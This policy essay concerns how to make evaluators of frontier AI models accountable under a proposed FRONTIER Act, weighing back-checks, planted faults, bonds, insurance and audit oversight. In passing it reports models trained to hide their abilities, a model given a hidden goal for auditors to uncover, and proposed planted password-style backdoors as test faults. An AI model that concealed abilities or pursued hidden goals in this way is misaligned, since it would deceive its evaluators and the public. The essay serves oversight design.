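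Putting one person's name on the report might counteract this. Since 2008, the partner in charge of a British audit has had to sign the report in their own name as well as the firm's. Joseph Carcello and Chan Li found signs of better auditing afterwards, including more reports with reservations about the accounts, along with higher fees. But the rule took effect during the financial crisis, which also gave auditors reason to be careful. The United States began requiring firms to disclose the partner's name in 2017, and Lauren Cunningham and colleagues found no clear improvement in quality. American partners do not sign in their own names, so signing may matter more than disclosure. American auditors also already faced a greater risk of lawsuits, so naming them may have had less effect.

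### Who signs under the FRONTIER Act

The July U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act would let a licensed verifier hire specialists for parts of the work, but the verifier "remains fully responsible" for the assessment and the report. If OpenAI's verifier hired SecureBio to test biology and Irregular to test hacking, the verifier would also be responsible for a danger that neither was hired to test for. In the worked example, the verifier corresponds to a single reviewer who bears the whole penalty, rather than one of two who split it.

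The specialists would also bear responsibility. Each subcontractor would have to meet all the verifier's obligations for the work it subcontracts, including the rules on qualifications and conflicts of interest. When it applies for its licence, the verifier must name the subcontractors it plans to use. It could also refuse to rehire a careless subcontractor, and it is better placed to judge their work than an injured member of the public.

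However, "fully responsible" means less than it seems to, because under section 5(q) the verifier's main risk would be losing its licence. A specialist without a licence would have none to lose, but it might be easier to sue than the verifier that hired it, since the immunity covers licensed organizations. The specialist could reply that the bill makes it "stand in the place of" the verifier and so gives it the same protection. But that phrase appears in a rule about obligations, and a court might well decide that it does not extend the immunity.

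The senior assessor who signs each report, normally the verifier's lead partner, must certify that the report is accurate, that the verifier was qualified and free of conflicts, and that the work followed the regulations. For the separate compliance audit, the lead auditor must sign the results, and the report must list everyone who took part. These rules are closer to the British rule than the American one, because the person signs instead of only having their name disclosed. But a lead partner can't personally check every test, and would have to trust the specialists on subjects like virology.

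Some responsibility would still be shared. Both the verifier and the compliance auditor would examine how the developer governs its safety work, so each might leave part of that job to the other. The government would also share responsibility, because the Under Secretary must find "every element" of the verifier's plan adequate, including its testing methods, before granting a licence. If a verifier followed its plan and missed a danger, it could point to the government's approval of the plan, and the government could point to the verifier's signature on the report.

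## What would make evaluators answer for misses without driving them away?

Re-testing evaluators' work before anyone is hurt could make them more careful than the threat of enormous damages after a disaster would. The effort model shows why, and we can also use it to compare the other remedies.

### Catching misses early

Suppose a common fund now pays the immune verifier from the earlier example, which has a $100 million licence at stake and faces a danger in one review out of ten. It then loses no business by reporting a danger. But if it can lose the licence only after a disaster, a miss still costs it just $2.5 million on average, and that figure would have to exceed $10 million before the verifier would look for dangers at all.

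Now suppose a second team does a back-check soon after each review and catches 30% of the dangers that the verifier missed. The average penalty for a miss rises to 0.3 × $100 million, or $30 million, and the verifier's best effort is:

e = ln(0.1 × 30) = ln 3 ≈ 1.1

The evaluator spends $1.1 million and finds 67% of dangers, even though nobody can sue it. To get the same effort through liability after a disaster, Congress would have to make the evaluator liable for $1.2 billion, which few evaluators have.

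The table shows how the result depends on the back-checker's skill. In the last column, the developer still pays, and the verifier loses $5 million of business by reporting a danger.

| Misses that the back-check catches | Average penalty for a miss | Dangers found, pooled payment | Dangers found, developer pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (wait for a disaster) | $2.5 million | None | None |
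| 10% | $10 million | None | None |
| 20% | $20 million | 50% | 33% |
| 30% | $30 million | 67% | 60% |
| 50% | $50 million | 80% | 78% |

Pooled payment achieves nothing here without a back-check. A good back-check works fairly well even when the developer pays. The 30% back-check leaves the public about $2.7 million better off per review than no testing would, before subtracting the cost of the back-check. The back-check could therefore cost more than the original review and still be worthwhile.

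All of this works only if a back-checker can find the fault, which may be hard. In an experiment the UK AI Security Institute published in December 2025, one team trained some models to hide their abilities, and a second team could not reliably tell which ones.

The government would also struggle to learn whether its back-checker was any good. At ten reviews a year, about one model a year would be dangerous. The verifier would miss one every three years, and the back-checker would catch one of those misses about every ten years.

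### Planting faults

Planted faults could provide evidence much faster. Someone secretly puts a known flaw into the material under review and sees whether the evaluator reports it. Airports similarly test their security staff by adding images of weapons to the X-rays of real bags.

Keeping the tests secret is important. In 1985, Hansen, Caudill and Boone reported that 13 American drug-testing laboratories made many mistakes on disguised samples and took more care with samples they knew were tests.

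In 2025, Anthropic researchers planted a fault in an AI model by training it to pursue a hidden goal, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, but the fourth, which could query the model but not inspect its internals, failed.

Planted faults also allow much smaller penalties. Only one review in ten contains a real danger, and the back-checker may overlook it, but every review can contain a planted fault, and whoever planted it always knows if the verifier missed it. If the verifier loses *K* million dollars for each planted fault it misses, its best effort is ln *K*. A $3 million penalty therefore leads it to find 67% of dangers, the same share as with the $100 million licence and a 30% back-check.

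The expected penalty is $1 million per review in both cases. The verifier loses $3 million in one review out of three with planted faults, whereas with the back-check alone it loses its whole business in one review out of 100, even if it tests as carefully as the scheme is meant to ensure. A small firm would probably prefer planted faults, and the fund could raise its fee by $1 million to compensate without weakening the incentive.

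These calculations assume that looking for planted faults also uncovers real dangers. A verifier that learned to recognize planted faults would look only for those. But planting a realistic danger, such as the ability to design a pathogen, would be reckless. Testers could use harmless substitutes, such as a model that reveals a password when someone phrases a request unusually, or a false entry in the developer's safety records. Finding these takes some of the same skills, but no knowledge of biology. The developer would also have to help build the altered model without warning the verifier.

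### Changing who pays, and when

With pooled payment, developers pay a levy into a fund, and someone else chooses the evaluator. The purest version assigns evaluators at random, as in the Gujarat trial. The levy could be small. A price of $2.1 million per review would cover testing and expected penalties, and ten reviews a year would cost less than 0.1% of the revenue of the roughly five companies the FRONTIER Act covers.

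Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* argues for independent funding because many assessors are small and depend on the companies they assess. *Frontier AI Auditing* discusses payment by insurers, regulators' funds, business customers and industry levies. It recommends none of them because there is so little evidence, but it calls for progress by the end of 2026. Six developers have instead promised to hire their own auditors by then.

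In May 2010 the Senate voted 64–35 to create such a system for credit ratings, with a board that would assign agencies to rate structured products. The final Dodd-Frank Act required the SEC to study the idea first, and the SEC never set up the board.

Random assignment works best when many evaluators can do the same job. A lottery among all AI evaluators might assign biologists to test hacking skills, and restricting it to specialists might leave only one or two entrants. Pooled payment also makes back-checks more necessary, because an evaluator with guaranteed work has less reason to do it well.

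Performance bonds and delayed pay give an evaluator something to lose even if it has no valuable licence. It could deposit a bond that it forfeits after a miss, or wait several years for part of its fee. The closest existing proposal, the "Vigilant Incentives" scheme from Bova et al., takes payments back after a miss.

The main difficulty is the size of the bond. With the 30% back-check, the bond would have to exceed $33 million before the evaluator looked for dangers at all. A small non-profit could hardly raise that, and holding back $1 million of its fee would make no difference. A $3 million bond for planted faults is more realistic, though it would still favour large firms that can afford to leave money untouched for years.

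### Paying outsiders and scoring forecasts

Outsiders can also recheck verifiers' work. A regulator could pay $1 million to the first person who demonstrates a serious danger that a verifier missed, and bill the verifier for the reward. Anthropic's experience with one safeguard suggests that having more people search can help. In 2024, 183 people spent up to two months attacking a prototype, and none found a universal way around it. When Anthropic opened a revised version to the public for a week in February 2025, one of the 339 participants found a universal way around that version.

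Outside evaluators need protection from developers, whose terms of use may forbid the necessary tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a safe harbour for independent testers, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). A safe harbour would stop developers from punishing people for looking for dangers, so it could bring in evaluators without excusing careless ones. Section 5(q) of the FRONTIER Act would instead stop victims from suing a verifier that failed to look for dangers.

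Employees may know about dangers that no outsider could find. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests bounties for whistleblowers who reveal that a developer has hidden something from its auditors. The SEC already pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases.

Bounties for outsiders could fail in the way Bova et al. found for auditors, because outsiders would give up once verifiers became thorough. Members of the public can also test only models they can use, so they may discover risks after the harm has begun.

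If evaluators published forecasts, others could assess their judgement without waiting for a catastrophe. For example, an evaluator could replace a warning that a model "may assist cyberattacks" with a forecast of a 3% chance that, within 90 days of release, an outsider will show the model breaking into a specified test network unaided. Readers could then grade each forecast with the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 and in which lower scores are better. The score is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

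| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | 0.94 | 0.0009 |
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |

An evaluator gets the best score on average by giving its honest estimate, so it cannot protect itself by always raising the alarm. If it gave 100 separate events a 1% chance each and five of them happened, it was almost certainly overconfident, since chance alone would produce five or more only about once in 300 times. Ten reviews a year with ten forecasts each would provide 100 forecasts, although those about the same model may all be wrong for the same reason.

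The catastrophes that matter most are too rare to score this way, and an evaluator who predicts minor break-ins well could still badly misjudge the risk of a pandemic. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a related practice, pre-registration, in which evaluators state their questions, measures and criteria for success before they see any results. This makes it harder to drop a test with awkward results.

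### Limiting liability without removing it

None of these schemes would do much to compensate victims. A law could allow lawsuits but cap damages for ordinary carelessness, or it could allow claims only for gross negligence, meaning an extreme departure from ordinary care. It could leave liability for fraud unlimited.

The European Commission recommended in 2008 that EU member states limit auditors' liability, except for deliberate wrongdoing. Germany already had a cap. After the payments company Wirecard collapsed, Germany raised the cap for auditors of listed companies from €4 million to €16 million in 2021 and removed it for gross negligence. Wirecard's auditors had for years approved accounts that included money that probably did not exist.

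A gross negligence rule would have helped the factory owners in the earlier $2 billion example, because their verifier skipped a test it had promised to do. The rule would also protect a verifier that chose a reasonable test and was unlucky. A cap would make the risk easier to insure, which should keep more evaluators in the market.

Capped liability adds little incentive in the effort model, however. Adding $100 million of it to the $100 million licence raises the average penalty for a miss from $2.5 million to $5 million, half of what it takes to make the verifier start looking. The better reason to keep limited liability is that lawsuits can uncover fraud and force evaluators to hand over documents.

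*Frontier AI Auditing* takes a position between full liability and section 5(q). It warns that auditors usually have far less money than developers and may refuse to examine the riskiest systems if they could face huge damages. It therefore supports some protection but rejects blanket immunity. Auditors would be protected only if they follow established good practice, and only if the protection doesn't leave harms for which neither the developer nor the auditor is liable.

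NTIA, a telecommunications agency in the US Commerce Department, similarly suggested that independent evaluation may depend on evaluators being both exposed to liability and protected from it. One commenter cited in its *Independent Evaluations* wanted AI audits to stay as close as possible to yes-or-no questions if auditors could be liable for false assurance. Narrowing audits this way would be a serious drawback of liability, because few of the important questions about frontier models are yes-or-no questions.

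### Making an insurer the client

Weil proposes making frontier developers carry liability insurance. An insurer that has to pay for the harm a developer causes wants an accurate assessment of the risk, and could itself hire the evaluator. It could also keep monitoring the developer and make coverage conditional on safety improvements. The government would set the minimum coverage and check that insurers could pay, without having to judge any AI model. Weil's example is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund and which rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians.

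Under this plan, section 5(q) could still stop the insurer from suing a careless verifier, but the insurer could hire another one next time.

In the effort model, an insurer that had to pay for the whole $1 billion of harm would want the evaluator to find 80% of dangers, the same as the public. A smaller policy quickly weakens its interest:

| Maximum the insurer would pay | Its average loss from a missed danger | Dangers it would pay to find |
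| --- | --- | --- |
| $1,000 million | $50 million | 80% |
| $500 million | $25 million | 60% |
| $200 million | $10 million | None |

For the same reason, insurance works badly for the worst catastrophes. If the possible harm were $100 billion, the public would want the evaluator to find 99.8% of dangers, but an insurer with a $1 billion limit would still pay to find only 80%.

COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and no private insurer could pay for an AI disaster on that scale. Weil concedes that for such risks an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. Weil's plan would therefore require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep some public oversight.

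Weil also suggests making all frontier developers share the cost of a catastrophe that any one of them causes. American law already does this for nuclear power, under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. But the country has more than 90 reactors to split the cost, and there are perhaps five frontier developers. The government could cover some of the remaining loss, as it does for terrorism insurance.

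Weil also suggests awarding punitive damages after near misses, based on the catastrophe that the developer's practices nearly caused. Like a back-check, this doesn't require waiting for the catastrophe. But a court would have to estimate how likely and how severe an event that never happened would have been.

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued in 2022 that insurers often do much less to reduce risk than this theory predicts. Raising the price of a policy or excluding a danger from it is easier than investigating the danger. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which Weil co-wrote, reports that some insurers have begun to exclude harm from AI. It predicts that insurance will work better for the ordinary risks of using AI than for the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. Weil responds that insurers have priced new risks before, including satellite launches when there was no history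 of losses to draw on.

### Auditing the auditors

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is the best-known model for supervising evaluators. Congress created it in 2002, after Enron's collapse, as a non-profit under the SEC. Every year it inspects the firms that audit more than 100 public companies, and it inspects most others at least every three years. It can fine a firm or stop it from auditing public companies.

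*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. This body would accredit auditors, discipline bad ones, and set standards subject to government approval. It could check an audit by having another auditor repeat it with the same access. To reduce the risk of capture, its board would include many people from outside both the AI and auditing industries, and several governments could appoint and remove members. Desai also wants independent quality reviews of AI assessors, and argues that assessors should disclose their commercial relationships before starting work.

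Research on the PCAOB is fairly encouraging. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox reported in 2011 that more than 600 small audit firms left the market after the 2002 reforms, and that these firms were of lower quality than those that stayed. In 2016, Phillip Lamoreaux found that foreign auditors gave more going-concern warnings if the board could inspect them. Oversight drove some auditors away, but mostly the worse ones. Similar losses could do more harm in AI evaluation, which has far fewer firms.

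Inspection plans can also leak. Former PCAOB staff who had joined KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, and the firm revised some of its paperwork before the inspections. KPMG paid $50 million in 2019 to settle SEC charges over this and cheating on training exams. A leaked list of planted AI faults would be just as useful to an evaluator.

An overseer can also become less demanding. Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* describes a PCAOB proposal to stop requiring the largest audit firms to hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls. As of June, its chair also wanted to revamp the inspection programme (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). By late August the board planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*), and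 in September it voted to ease the quality-control standard (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB relaxes QC 1000 quality control standard*). Some of these changes may only remove pointless paperwork, but they show that a board can weaken its own rules without Congress abolishing it.

Staffing might be the biggest obstacle for an AI board. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that only a few hundred people test frontier AI at specialized non-profits and government institutes. The board would have to recruit from the same small group it oversaw.

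### What an audit could have found

Before penalizing an evaluator for missing a risk, someone has to decide what a competent evaluator would have found. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which would show readers how thorough an audit was.

| Level | Length and cost | What it can still miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Abilities that only skilled prompting reveals; any deliberate concealment |
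| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months; $1 million or more | Problems in systems that it did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 (high) | Years; several million dollars a year | Extremely sophisticated deception; tampered hardware |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Completely new ways of evading checks |

At AAL-1, the auditor mostly takes the company's statements on trust. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests and confirms that the model it examined is the one customers use. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, it described the two highest levels as not yet feasible.

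These levels could help a court or licensing agency set a fair standard. An AAL-1 auditor may have done nothing wrong if it misses an ability that takes months of expert work to uncover, but it should notice if the model writes working attack code in a standard test. An AAL-2 auditor that never repeats any of the developer's tests has not done what it promised.

Developers may buy the cheapest level of audit, while the public hears only that someone audited the model. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that badly designed assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people. It cites a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

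### Carelessness or bad luck?

An experiment supports the worry that juries would judge misses too harshly in hindsight. In 1995, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people about a city that could pay for a precaution against flooding. Among those who had to decide in advance, 24% thought the risk justified the precaution. Among others, who were told that the city had not taken it and a flood had followed, 57% judged the city negligent. Warning people about this hindsight bias made no significant difference.

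A single miss is also weak evidence of carelessness. Suppose one verifier in ten never looks for dangers, while the others find 67% of them. After one miss, the chance that a verifier never looks rises from 10% to only 25%. After three misses in a row, it is about 75%. An agency that revoked a licence after one miss would usually be punishing a careful verifier. Testing verifiers on a series of planted faults would give the agency a much fairer basis for its decision.

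After a real miss, investigators could give several other teams the same version of the model, with the access, time and tools that were available at the original review. They would need to hide which model had caused the disaster, perhaps by mixing it with others. The results would suggest different explanations:

| What investigators find | Most likely explanation |
| --- | --- |
| The evaluator skipped a promised test or misreported its result | Carelessness or dishonesty |
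| Most of the other teams find the danger | Carelessness |
| A few of them find it | Bad luck or a debatable choice of tests |
| Nobody finds it without newer methods | The evaluator could not have been expected to catch it |
| Teams find it only with information that the developer withheld | Concealment by the developer |

This would take time, money and good records, and the developer would have to keep old versions of its models. CDT (2025) recommends that auditors disclose their methods, their assumptions and the version of the system they examined. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) criticizes the FRONTIER Act on the grounds that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. Evaluators have a good reason to keep such records if they know the records may later clear them of fault.

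### Independent inquiries

An independent body could investigate serious incidents and near misses. The obvious model is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes and can demand evidence. It doesn't decide who should pay, and federal law bars the use of its reports in damages suits. This makes it easier for people to admit mistakes, though victims must build their own case from the underlying facts.

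The Cyber Safety Review Board, a similar body for computer security, began work in 2022 and published a scathing report on Microsoft in 2024, despite having no power to demand documents. The Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025, while they were investigating Chinese hacking of American telephone companies. An AI board would need a legal basis that made it harder to close, and the power to obtain confidential test results from the evaluator and the developer.

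### Making government evaluators answer

Bonds, licences and insurance have little effect on a government institute, because taxpayers would fund any bond and federal testers can't be held personally liable for ordinary mistakes. Congress could instead require CAISI to run specified tests before it reports on a model. Under *Berkovitz*, failing to run a required test would remove the main barrier to a lawsuit. Each test could expire after six months unless officials renewed it, which would stop the list from becoming obsolete but take up staff time that CAISI can barely spare.

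Inspectors general, who investigate federal departments from within, can do back-checks on government evaluators. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover teams from the Homeland Security inspector general had carried fake weapons and explosives through airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Within hours, the government reassigned the acting head of the agency responsible for the checkpoints. This happened without a lawsuit or an actual attack. But when undercover teams tried again in 2017, the failure rate was reportedly still about 80%, so embarrassment alone did not fix the problem.

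The Commerce Department's inspector general could test CAISI by giving it a model with a planted fault. Moving CAISI's work to the White House would make that harder, because the Executive Office of the President has no inspector general. Presidents can also remove inspectors general, and President Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025. A federal judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

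The Government Accountability Office works for Congress, so the White House has less control over it. It could examine whether CAISI followed its own procedures, and Britain's National Audit Office could do the same for the AI Security Institute. Neither office can order an agency to change, and both would need outside specialists to judge whether the tests themselves were any good.

A law could require government testers to publish, within 30 days, which version they examined, what they tested, what they left out and how confident they were. This would let many more people check their work. But publishing the tests would help attackers and let developers train their models to pass. CAISI could instead give the test details to the Government Accountability Office under seal before each release, so that investigators could later see what it had known and when.
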